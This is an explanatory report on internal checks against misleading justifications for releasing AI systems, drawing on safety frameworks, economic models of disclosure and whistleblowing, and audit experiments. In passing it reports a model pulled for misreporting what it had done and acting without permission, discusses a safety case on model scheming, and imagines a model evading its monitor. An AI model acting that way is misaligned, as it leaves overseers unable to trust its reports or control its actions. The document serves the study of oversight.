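# Internal checks against misleading justifications for high-stakes AI deployments

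## What counts as a misleading case for deployment, and who is meant to catch it

A deployment justification consists of the claims and evidence that reach the people deciding whether a company should put an AI system to use. It may run to one slide or a hundred pages, and the system may be meant for the public, a few selected customers or only the company's own staff. A justification is misleading when it leaves the decision-makers with a false belief, through false statements, omission, selected results or staged evidence. The stakes can be very large. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

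That document is a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what must be in place before it proceeds. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, covers twelve such frameworks in the December 2025 update of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). All twelve developers describe safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability. Nine name conditions under which they would halt a deployment, and seven commit to tests that do not underestimate what a model can do. These commitments all depend on honest reporting inside the company, because crossing a danger threshold triggers nothing if the reviewers receive the wrong score.

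### One release, step by step

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can operate a computer for a user, and the product team wants to sell it to every customer next month. The developer follows roughly the process OpenAI prescribes for itself. The team tests the model and compiles the results in a report on its capabilities. An internal review body reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If it has, the team writes a second report covering the safeguards, the remaining risk and the limits of the information. The review body then recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes other conditions. Executives accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

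A case for deployment can mislead because of how the model was tested. A team testing for dangerous abilities usually hopes for a low score, and low scores are easy to get. OpenAI's rules therefore call for testing at the highest settings, on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software, and for treating even that result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. A test that reverses those conditions is a *test designed to be passed*, meaning that a favourable result gives little information about the risk. In the invented company, the team asks the model to break into a network, using the version trained to refuse such requests, and reports that the model could not do it.

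*Selective reporting* can mislead even when the test isn't rigged and the reported result is true. For example, a team might run a safety test five times with slightly different settings and present only the run that the model passed. If an unsafe model has a one-in-five chance of passing each run by luck, and the runs are independent, it has about a two-in-three chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least once.

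Next the team writes the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators introduced the method for nuclear power in 1965, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new procedures. A safety case most naturally misleads by omission. For example, it might report that monitoring software caught 95% of harmful actions in trials but leave out that the largest customers will have the software switched off. Philosophers disagree about whether such silence is deception, since keeping people ignorant differs from making them believe something false. Rule 10b-5 of American securities law, which *ESG Securities Fraud* (2022) quotes in full, offers a workable standard. It covers both untrue statements of material fact and the omission of facts without which other statements would mislead.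 By that standard, the omission about large customers is misleading because the 95% figure suggests that the monitoring protects everyone.

A safety case can also leave unintended gaps, which a hurried executive can fill with whatever interpretation is most reassuring. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a three-month review by six outside reviewers of a public safety case that Google DeepMind had written for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers could not tell whether the "internal deployment" it covered meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They also found no definition of the "severe harm" that the argument was supposed to rule out.

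Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI developers tend to write safety cases after development, when the argument amounts to saying that they looked for problems and found none. Aviation engineers base their safety case on design decisions made throughout development, with testing as one part of it. Safety engineers call a safety case that merely confirms a decision already made "paper safety". Writing the case only at the end also makes it easier to pick favourable results, because the writers can already see all of them.

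At the meeting with the review body, the product lead says "legal has cleared this" when the legal department has never seen the plan. This is a *false statement*, and one phone call would expose it. OpenAI has faced an allegation of this kind. A *staged demonstration* is harder to catch. The presenter asks the model, live, to delete a customer's files, and it refuses, because the team has rehearsed that exact request until the refusal was certain. No one has said anything untrue, but deceiving someone does not require a statement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) points out. Kant's example is a person who packs a bag as if leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief. A rehearsed demonstration is harmless if the audience knows about the rehearsal.

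The executives still have to agree, and the review body has asked for two more weeks of tests. Relying on a rumour, the product lead now tells the executives that a rival will release a similar model on Monday without any safeguards, so waiting would be reckless. An *invented or exaggerated emergency* shifts attention from whether the system is safe to whether delay is worse, and it takes away the time to check. OpenAI has a written rule for a very similar situation. It may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection, but only once it has rigorously confirmed that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's.

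Deployments usually expand after the first release, and each expansion needs its own justification. OpenAI treats research, use by its own staff and outside release as separate stages, with a safety review before each advance. For its Astra model, it added a compulsory alignment test before wider use inside the company. People can easily use earlier approvals to make a misleading case for an expansion. "The review body has approved this model" may be true of a closely watched trial with fifty engineers and still mislead when the proposal is to give the model to ten thousand. Philosophers call a true statement made to create a false belief a palter.

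### Lies, self-deception and disagreement

On the traditional definition, to lie is to tell someone something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. A test lead who passes on a wrong figure in good faith has therefore not lied, but a manager who says that legal has approved, while believing that it has not, has lied even if legal had in fact approved.

Some speakers have no belief about whether what they say is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man who persuades a woman that a bridge is safe while knowing nothing about it. On one influential definition, he deceives her if the bridge turns out to be dangerous. A manager who announces legal clearance without having checked is in the same position. *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, a conceptual map for ethicists, uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit" for this indifference to the truth.

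Self-deception is different, and philosophers dispute nearly everything about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives most space to Alfred Mele's account, in which a person forms a false belief because a motive biases how they treat the evidence, even though the evidence they have favours the opposite conclusion. They need not intend to deceive. This account fits people who test their own product. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, warns that researchers and engineers with strong reasons to ship quickly may play down worrying results "consciously or not". In the invented company, the test lead sees the model evade its monitor in three runs out of forty and attributes them to a software glitch, an explanation nobody would have looked for if three odd runs had been the only passes.

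The dispute over DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example of honest disagreement. DeepMind argued that a model could do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a working awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. The outside reviewers replied that severe harm does not require stealth, citing the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost over $460 million in 2012 after it installed faulty code that sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes. They also found that a key premise, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, rested on a short paragraph of analogy, although DeepMind had labelled its support "threat modelling and examples". None of this requires anyone to have lied. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests, but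 disagreed with it about what the argument proves.

Lies, self-deception and honest disagreement need different remedies. A company can counter lies by inspecting original records and punishing the people it catches. The threat of punishment does much less against self-deception, because the person sees nothing to hide. It makes more sense to set the pass mark and the rules of interpretation before the results arrive, or to have someone without a stake read them. When the disagreement is honest, the decision-makers need to hear both views, and punishing the side that turns out to be wrong would mostly teach staff to write less down.

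California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, draws a similar line. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances", according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists that exception among the changes that narrowed the bill. On a plain reading, both conditions must hold, so the exception would not protect a developer that had talked itself into a sincere but unreasonable belief.

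### The checks, and the three lines

The simplest check is to have people other than a model's builders test it too. Schuett notes that developers often evaluate their own models during training, though a separate team may test them again before release with prompts the builders have never seen. This separation makes a test harder to rig, but it does not control what happens to the results afterwards. That is the job of the internal review body, which reads the whole case and can send it back, although it mostly sees what the team gives it.

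Other checks get information by a different route. A reporting channel lets the engineer who remembers the four failed runs tell someone outside the line of management. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of test results and of the review body's recommendation, so a tester can at least compare the summary with what happened. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law goes further by requiring large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and protecting employees who tell the authorities about materially false safety statements. Incident reports make it possible to compare the justification with what the system did. They come too late for the first release but in time for the next expansion. Outside assessors can examine the system themselves if the company lets them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has promised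 four organisations access to unfinished versions of its models, its source code and training data, and the engineers responsible.

Large companies commonly organize their internal checks according to *The Three Lines Model*, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. The first line is the managers who make and sell the product, and they are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance or security, who help the managers and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

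In the invented company, the product team belongs to the first line and the review body to the second. An internal auditor would pull the log of test runs, find five where the report shows one, and tell the board that the company's test reports are unreliable, without reassessing whether the model is safe. According to Schuett, the chief risk officer reports how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report. Boards need the auditor's assessment because outside directors work part-time and get most of their information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear.

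Internal audit, the third line, is of little use unless it is independent. The IIA takes independence to mean answering to the board, having unrestricted access to people and data, and working free of interference. Anyone with management responsibilities is not independent of management, so even a risk officer who reports directly to the board belongs to the second line. By the same reasoning, so does a review body made up of company leaders. A small developer may merge the first two lines, since they are roles rather than departments, but if its auditors take on management work, someone else has to check that work.

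Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows things down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether particular people can recognise bad practices. An auditor who knows little about AI testing will probably not spot a test designed to be passed. Adding more checkers may not solve the problem either, because boards can tire of receiving many uncoordinated reports while gaps remain.

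### What an effective check would do

A check against misleading claims can work in three ways. It can deter them, as when a product lead doesn't falsely claim legal clearance because the reviewers always call the legal department. It can detect them before the decision, rather than in an inquiry two years later. And it can change the decision, as when executives learn of the four failed runs and postpone the release. A company can succeed at one without the others. For example, reviewers might find every omission, but that protects nobody if the executives release the system anyway.

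Success at any of these is hard to see from outside, and often from inside. There is no record of the lies that were deterred, and the number of misleading cases caught is hard to interpret without knowing how many there were. Catching ten in a year may mean that reviewers are sharp or that the company is dishonest, and catching none may mean that the company is honest or that reviewers missed them. Companies also make deployment decisions in private and for mixed reasons. The outside reviewers of the DeepMind safety case, for example, could not establish whether it had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5. A release that hurts no one is weak evidence of success, since an unsafe system can, by luck, cause no harm for a long time.

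Decisions changed by internal tests occasionally become public. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after such tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. By that account, the testers raised their concerns and the leadership accepted them, so the episode is weak evidence about how the same process would treat a team that wanted to hide its results. It was also an easy case, because safety and commercial interest both favored dropping the release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users.

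Because so little can be observed directly, the evidence has to come from several kinds of source. Theory can predict when people will mislead a reviewer and what would stop them. In experiments, researchers can plant errors and so know what there was to find. Company statistics and research registries cover ordinary practice on a large scale, while official inquiries into aviation, spaceflight, banking and government reconstruct single failures in detail. The evidence on AI companies themselves consists of a few documented cases, the written rules, and outside assessments of whether the companies follow those rules.

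## Why staff mislead reviewers and what theory says would stop them

A product lead who falsely claims legal clearance is taking a gamble. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, analysed lawbreaking in these terms and singled out the chance of detection and the size of the punishment as things the authorities can change. Suppose the product lead values an early release at 10, in a unit covering money, status and career, and would lose 40 if exposed. The expected gain from misleading the reviewers exceeds the expected loss whenever the chance of detection is below 25%, since 25% of 40 is 10.

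Doubling the loss to 80 lowers the break-even chance to 12.5% and costs the company almost nothing, whereas better detection takes up skilled people's time. A well-known conclusion from Becker's model is therefore that severe penalties save money on enforcement. However, a company that wants to deter misleading claims will mostly have to get better at detecting them. An employer can usually do little worse than dismiss someone and damage their reputation, and a manager who plans to leave after the launch may not care much. People who have talked themselves into believing their results expect no punishment at all.

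An organization can catch more misleading cases by adding checks, if the checks are independent. Suppose the review body catches 60% of misleading cases and an internal audit also catches 60%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 16% of cases (0.4 × 0.4), so together they catch 84%. If both read the same file from the same team, both miss anything the file leaves out, and together they still catch only 60%. That difference can determine whether staff gain overall by misleading reviewers. If misleading gains them 10 and being caught loses them 15, the expected loss is 9 with the shared file, which is less than the gain, and 12.6 with independent checks, which is more.

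Independence also depends on how people respond to the checks. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, criticise legal scholars for treating a defendant's possible offences as unrelated events, when a calculating offender considers the rules of conviction in choosing which to commit. Likewise, a product lead who knows that the auditors pull test logs but never call the legal department will leave the logs alone and lie about legal clearance.

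### Running a test until it passes

Selective reporting is hard to detect because everything in the report is true. An unsafe system that passes 20% of independent runs by luck has about a 67% chance of passing at least one of five runs and an 89% chance of passing at least one of ten.

Reporting only the best of several test runs can lead reviewers to approve a system they should reject. Suppose that 30% of the systems they see are safe, and that a safe system passes any given run 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. If staff run the test once and report a pass, the chance that the system is safe is 66%. If they run it five times and report only the best result, a pass means the chance is 39%. Reviewers who require at least a 50% chance of safety should approve the first system and reject the second, but the two reports look the same.

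Repeated runs of one model on the same questions are rarely fully independent, which makes the 67% too high. But teams can vary much more than the run. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the model, the prompt wording, the sampling settings and what to report. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, tried 384 combinations of nine analysis choices. The choice of scoring method could create an apparent safety finding or reverse it.

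If the test and the reporting rule are fixed before the first run, staff can't gain by choosing them after seeing the results. The table uses the same invented figures as before.

| Rule | Unsafe systems that pass | Safe systems that pass | Chance that a passing system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, named in advance | 20% | 90% | 66% |
| Best of five, others unreported | 67% | over 99.9% | 39% |
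| All five reported, at least four must pass | 0.7% | 92% | 98% |

Five runs make the test much worse if the team picks among them and much better if it has to report them all.

*Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026), a paper on data analysis done with AI, describes what such a commitment should contain. The analyst names one main analysis, states what would make the result untrustworthy, and promises to disclose every variant tried, whatever the outcome. The analyst also declares any stake in the result, since the risk is higher when analysts report to the leaders who launched the programme. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third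 party.

Researchers can preregister an analysis even for AI models that do not exist yet. In March 2026, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) committed to datasets, 11 configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds, then applied them to six models released later. Clinical researchers register trials for similar reasons, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

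*Identification Design* (2025) observes that rules of this kind either limit the analyst's choices or make departures from the plan visible afterwards. A company needs both, because otherwise a team can try ten versions of a test in private and then register the one that worked. An automatic log of every run would expose this, as long as the team cannot edit the log or run tests outside it.

Even a test that is run once and reported honestly can attract bad applicants if approval is worth enough. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical drug company that knows its drug does not work. A trial costs $10 million, and 5% of useless drugs pass. If approval brings in $100 million, the company would lose $5 million on average, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval brings in $1 billion, it would gain $40 million on average. If 20 useless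 drugs were then tested for every effective one, and the trial passed 80% of effective drugs, 56% of approved drugs would be useless. If only 0.5% of useless drugs passed, the company would again lose money on average by running the trial. Reviewers should therefore set a stricter pass mark when more money depends on the release.

In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) extend this to applicants who can stop testing whenever they like. They measure evidence with a running score called an e-process. If the product is bad, the score has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the testing goes on. So if approval requires a score of 20 and pays no more than 20 times the cost of entry, an applicant with a bad product can't make a profit on average, even by choosing when to stop.

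In both models, the cost of entry deters bad applicants. An AI product team may need only a few hours of computing for another test run, while the release could be worth a fortune. If trying is free, a pass mark won't deter the team unless an unsafe system can never meet it. The company would have to penalize failure, for example by raising the pass mark after each failed attempt.

### Choosing a test that flatters the system

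A team that registers one test, runs it once and reports the result truthfully can still win approval for many unsafe systems by choosing the right test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who decides how to investigate a defendant but must report the full outcome to the judge. The numbers in that example apply directly to a safety review.

Suppose 30 of 100 systems are safe. The reviewers know this proportion and approve a system if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without a test they reject every system, and with a perfect test they approve the 30 safe ones. The team instead picks a test that all 30 safe systems pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A system that passes is then exactly 50% likely to be safe, so the reviewers approve all 60. Nobody has made a false statement, and the reviewers know how the test works and why the team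 chose it.

The reviewers also gain nothing from the test, which benefits only the team. They decide correctly in 70 cases, by approving 30 safe systems and rejecting 40 unsafe ones, but they would have been right in the same number of cases if they had rejected every system without looking at any.

Registering the test in advance would not help here, because Kamenica and Gentzkow already assume that the prosecutor cannot hide or distort the result. Who designs the test therefore matters as much as who reports the result. Reviewers who choose the test can pick the one that best separates safe from unsafe systems. If they cannot choose it, they can commit to approving a system only when it is more likely to be safe. If they require a 90% probability of safety, the test that wins the team the most approvals lets through only one unsafe system in 21, and approvals fall to about 33 in 100.

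Reviewers can only make these calculations if they know how often unsafe systems pass, and for a new AI test, perhaps nobody knows. Reviewers could find out by running the test on models that someone has deliberately made unsafe, though these may be easier to catch than models that became unsafe by accident. OpenAI's rule that testers use the highest settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses also helps, because it rules out some of the tests that make a system look safer than it is.

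### What reviewers can learn from silence

Reviewers can sometimes learn from what a team leaves out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why in 1981. Suppose every system has a safety score from 1 to 10, and the team that built it knows the score and can prove it without expense or effort. A team with a 10 will show it. Reviewers then know that a silent team has at most a 9. If they assume a silent team has the average remaining score, 5, a team with a 9 does better to show its score too. The same applies to an 8, then a 7, until only teams with a 1 have no reason to disclose. Reviewers can therefore infer the lowest score from silence, even if no rule requires disclosure.

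This fails if reviewers cannot tell whether a score exists. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) allows for managers who have no information, which in this setting means that a team with a bad score can pass as a team with no score. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and an untested system is worth 50 on average. If half the teams have a score, those with scores below about 41 stay silent, because reviewers will assume a silent team's system is worth about 41. If 90% of teams have a score, the cut-off drops to 24, and at 99% it drops to 9.

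*Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (Dye) finds that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. This is a second argument for the log of test runs. Even if the log lists only dates, reviewers can see that four runs are missing from the report. Information from other sources may also help. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) finds that managers still disclose only sufficiently good news to investors who have their own sources, but that public information can lead managers to disclose more.

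Reviewers also have to act on the inference. If they treat a missing result as neutral, every team with a below-average score does better by saying nothing. A busy review body may well treat gaps as neutral, since they usually have an innocent explanation, such as a crashed run or a late change to the test.

### Whether a colleague reports it

Often only the writer's colleagues know that a justification is misleading. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models how such colleagues in Britain's National Health Service decide whether to report. Let B be the value to the worker of a successful report, which here includes the value they place on stopping the harm. Let c be what the worker loses by reporting, whatever the outcome, and P the punishment if managers reject the report. The worker gains from reporting only if the chance that managers uphold the report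 is greater than (P + c)/(B + P).

With B = 10, P = 5 and c = 1, the worker needs a 40% chance of success. The required chance falls to 10% if there is no punishment and rises to 70% if the punishment P is 20. Ercole assumes that a worker whose report succeeds escapes punishment. If the worker is punished either way, the required chance is (P + c)/B, which is 60% in the first example.

Staff have reason to fear retaliation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found retaliation in 57–67% of its cases. At least 40% of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their report. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, so B has to include more than money. These rates are not typical, because the sample came from lists of famous whistleblowers and left out failed reports and people who stayed silent.

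Protection against retaliation lowers P, but it may not raise the chance of success. Suppose an engineer reports the four missing runs and the managers question the two colleagues who carried them out. To back the engineer, the colleagues must explain why they signed the report. In Ercole's model, this burden can keep colleagues quiet even if they believe the whistleblower, and protecting the whistleblower does not reduce it. Reports then increase, but the number that managers uphold stays the same. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which protection likewise produced more reports without the expected gains in detection and deterrence. Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who come forward, like the leniency competition authorities offer cartel members.

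Heavy penalties can also silence witnesses. In Pei and Strulovici's model, a judge convicts someone who has probably committed at least one offence, even if it is unclear which one. If the penalty is severe enough, conviction takes two accusations, so a calculating offender with two opportunities misbehaves at most once. A witness to that offence can guess that the other potential witness saw nothing. Expecting to be the only accuser, and fearing retaliation if the accusation fails, the witness has reason to keep quiet. Reports become less informative and offences more frequent, so a milder penalty can deter better. If the judge instead decides each accusation separately, severe penalties deter, as in Becker's model. A company with several complaints about one executive must also choose whether to judge them together or separately, and pooling them is tempting because together they look more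 convincing.

Workers also report honest justifications by mistake. Suppose 5% of deployment justifications are misleading and staff report 80% of those, but also 10% of the honest ones because they misread a result or lack context. Out of 1,000 justifications, the company receives 40 correct reports and 95 mistaken ones. Halting a release after every report would mostly punish honest teams, while ignoring most reports would make each one less likely to succeed and discourage the next worker from reporting. In a model of higher and lower courts, *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2014) finds that whistleblowing is most informative when it is rare, and that beyond a certain point more of it reduces compliance. Quickly checking reports against the test log would settle many of them before anyone had to stop a release.

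Acting on every report can also expose the person who made it. If investigations only follow reports, a manager under investigation can conclude that someone reported them and threaten retaliation. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* finds that authorities who respond too readily can stop people from reporting for this reason. Random audits would make it harder for the manager to tell whether anyone had made a report.

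The political scientist Michael Ting describes conditions under which banning whistleblowing may be best. In his model, a manager decides whether to approve a project, and an employee can reveal its quality to a politician who can overrule the manager. Protecting the employee is always beneficial if the manager leans towards rejection, but if the manager leans towards approval, the effort lost by protecting the employee may outweigh the value of the information. An executive eager to release a product leans towards approval. However, the result depends on how much harm a bad approval does, and the argument for a ban is much weaker if one bad release could kill thousands of people.

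### Optimism and strategic misrepresentation

Most of these models assume that someone knows the truth and is hiding it. Bent Flyvbjerg has spent much of his career studying how often this is true of large construction projects. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005) reports that rail projects on average cost 44.7% more and carried 51.4% fewer passengers than planners had estimated at the time of the decision to build. Nine in ten transport projects went over budget, and cost estimates had not improved in 70 years. Honest technical errors should make estimates too high as well as too low, and should shrink with experience, so Flyvbjerg rejects them as the main cause.

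*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), also by Flyvbjerg, distinguishes the two remaining explanations by intent. Optimism bias is self-deception, while strategic misrepresentation is deliberate distortion. A consultant who had asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low told Flyvbjerg that the engineer answered, "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

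The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo put more weight on optimism than on misrepresentation. They disputed the assumption that experts would have learned from decades of overruns if their mistakes were honest. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) reports that Flyvbjerg and Kahneman later agreed that both causes operate and that the balance depends on pressure. In their view, optimism dominates when little is at stake, and misrepresentation dominates when a chief executive or minister "must" have the project.

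This is plausible, but the overruns alone cannot prove it, since both causes produce low estimates. Selection could also contribute without any bias. If ten teams make honest but imprecise estimates and the cheapest proposal wins, the winning estimate will usually be too low. AI companies face the same problem when they choose among candidate models by their safety scores.

The right remedy depends on why staff mislead reviewers, because those who are sincerely too optimistic may welcome a correction that those who mislead deliberately would evade. Flyvbjerg favours reference class forecasting, which works on both groups. As *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) explains, the method starts from the actual outcomes of similar past projects and so avoids relying on the team's own judgement. AI developers have no such record for catastrophes, but they could use the method for more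 modest claims, such as how far a monitor that caught 95% of harmful actions in trials is likely to fall below that rate in use.

### When the chief executive is the one misleading

When a chief executive is determined to go ahead with a release, the pressure is at the high end of Flyvbjerg's scale. The models' assumptions are weakest there, starting with the assumption that people calculate sensibly. Flyvbjerg cites experiments in which feeling powerful made people more optimistic about risk and more prone to several biases. A chief executive may therefore underestimate the chance of being caught, or sincerely believe a claim that the evidence does not support.

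The penalty is also less certain for a chief executive. A product lead can expect to lose their job for lying to the review body, but only the board can dismiss the chief executive. The board may never have decided how it would respond to such a lie, or may think the company cannot manage without the chief executive. The gain is larger too. If the chief executive values the release at 100 and the loss from dismissal at 40, they benefit from misleading the review body even when detection is certain.

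The weakest assumption is that the reviewer wants the truth. Reviewers who owe their jobs to the chief executive may also want the release, or may not dare to oppose it. In the persuasion example, reviewers willing to approve a system with a 25% chance of being safe would need no test, since every system starts with a 30% chance. Better tests and complete logs are of little use if the reviewers have already decided to approve. A second check also adds little if both groups of reviewers answer to the same person. Flyvbjerg found that powerful people deliberately keep experts out of meetings when much is at stake, in which case the reviewers' doubts may never reach the people deciding.

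The board can still refuse, but part-time directors depend on executives for most of their information. A chief executive who also influences the choice of tests, access to the log and the handling of staff reports can distort all of it at once. The board can catch this only if it has at least one source of evidence that the chief executive cannot edit or dismiss.

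## Experiments on auditors, dissent and reporting

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, often for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for two years at a randomly chosen half of 473 factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

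Under the reform, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central fund paid that auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whereas factories outside the reform reported paying about 24,000. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund also began to tie pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

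Towards the end, the colleges also visited factories outside the reform without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported 7% of readings for airborne particles above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had also reported 73% of readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% for the colleges. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings in ordinary audits were false passes.

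The reform cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories in the reform, so the drop was not simply a result of attracting more honest auditors.

The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reform group than in the comparison group. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Honest reports probably affected the worst polluters most because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than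 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The researchers introduced the parts together, so nobody knows how much each contributed, though the timing gives some hints. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, and auditors outside the reform became more accurate after the colleges had checked one of their factories. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the money without reporting more accurately.

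### What an AI developer could copy

The repeat measurements are the easiest part to copy. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can store the exact version of a model and have a second team rerun a random fifth of the safety tests on it. If the product team doesn't know which tests will be rerun, it risks being caught whenever it invents or cherry-picks a score. Reruns would not expose a test designed to be passed, because the second team would get the same reassuring result. The colleges in Gujarat could use standard methods to measure known pollutants, but a second team of AI testers would sometimes have to write its own prompts and choose its own tools.

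Assigning testers at random requires a pool to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while a developer may have only one evaluation team. Someone outside the product team could still decide which evaluators examine which model. The equivalent of the central fund would be a rule that product leaders have no say over the budget, bonuses or promotion of the people who test their models. The same conflict of interest arises when developers pay outside assessors.

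Bonuses for accuracy are harder to apply to AI deployments. They worked where a second reading could be treated as the correct answer, but no such reading exists for a judgement that a model is unable to contribute to a catastrophe. Paying testers a bonus for every danger they find would be worse, because they could earn it by raising false alarms.

A developer would also need a substitute for the regulator. In Gujarat, the people who drew the lots and ordered the repeat visits did not work for the factories. Inside a company, the chief executive could quietly change the draw or cancel the reruns, so the board, or an internal auditor who reports to it, would have to control both.

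### Hotlines on paper and in practice

Many companies print a number for anonymous reports in their code of conduct. In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested the reporting channels of nearly 250 large American companies. One fifth of the companies had an obstacle such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong website. About 10% did not respond promptly.

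*The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, describes how one company's employee told Soltes that the number was wrong, then used caller ID to ring back and offer to take the "anonymous" report after all. Another company's anonymous address accepted email only from identifiable company accounts. In their codes of conduct, 13% of companies discouraged anonymous reporting, and companies with more recent regulatory violations were more likely to do so. Broken channels, however, were more common at companies whose characteristics predicted sound financial controls. A board therefore has to test the hotline by calling it, because a well-run finance department isn't evidence that it works.

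Soltes sent each company four messages over two months about possible bribery, manipulated accounts, harassment and discrimination. Each message asked what to do, which gave the company a reason to answer. More than 90% of companies answered in good time, which counts against the view that companies set up hotlines and then ignore them.

Companies gave conflicting answers to the bribery message, in which a city councillor who might later vote on the company's planning applications wanted to use its car park for a child's school. Most asked for more information, but 46 answered outright, split almost evenly between approving and refusing the request. One approved it as a way of being a good neighbour, while another replied that its anti-bribery and lobbying policies specifically prohibited it.

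Soltes did not follow any report through to an investigation, and a company can have a good hotline but poor investigators. The paper quotes the forensic audit manager of the security company ADT, who found more than seven hotline calls, going back two years, about one scheme that nobody had properly investigated. The scheme cost the company more than $100,000, and acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

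An AI developer could cheaply copy Soltes's method by having its auditors send invented reports through its own reporting channel and recording who reads them, how soon, and what that person does. At least one report should accuse a senior executive, because a company has most reason to mishandle those reports and none of the messages Soltes describes made such an accusation.

### Loyalty and bias

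Many of the auditors in Gujarat seem to have made up their figures, and people who know they are lying can stop if their incentives improve. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) studied people who may not have known they were biased.

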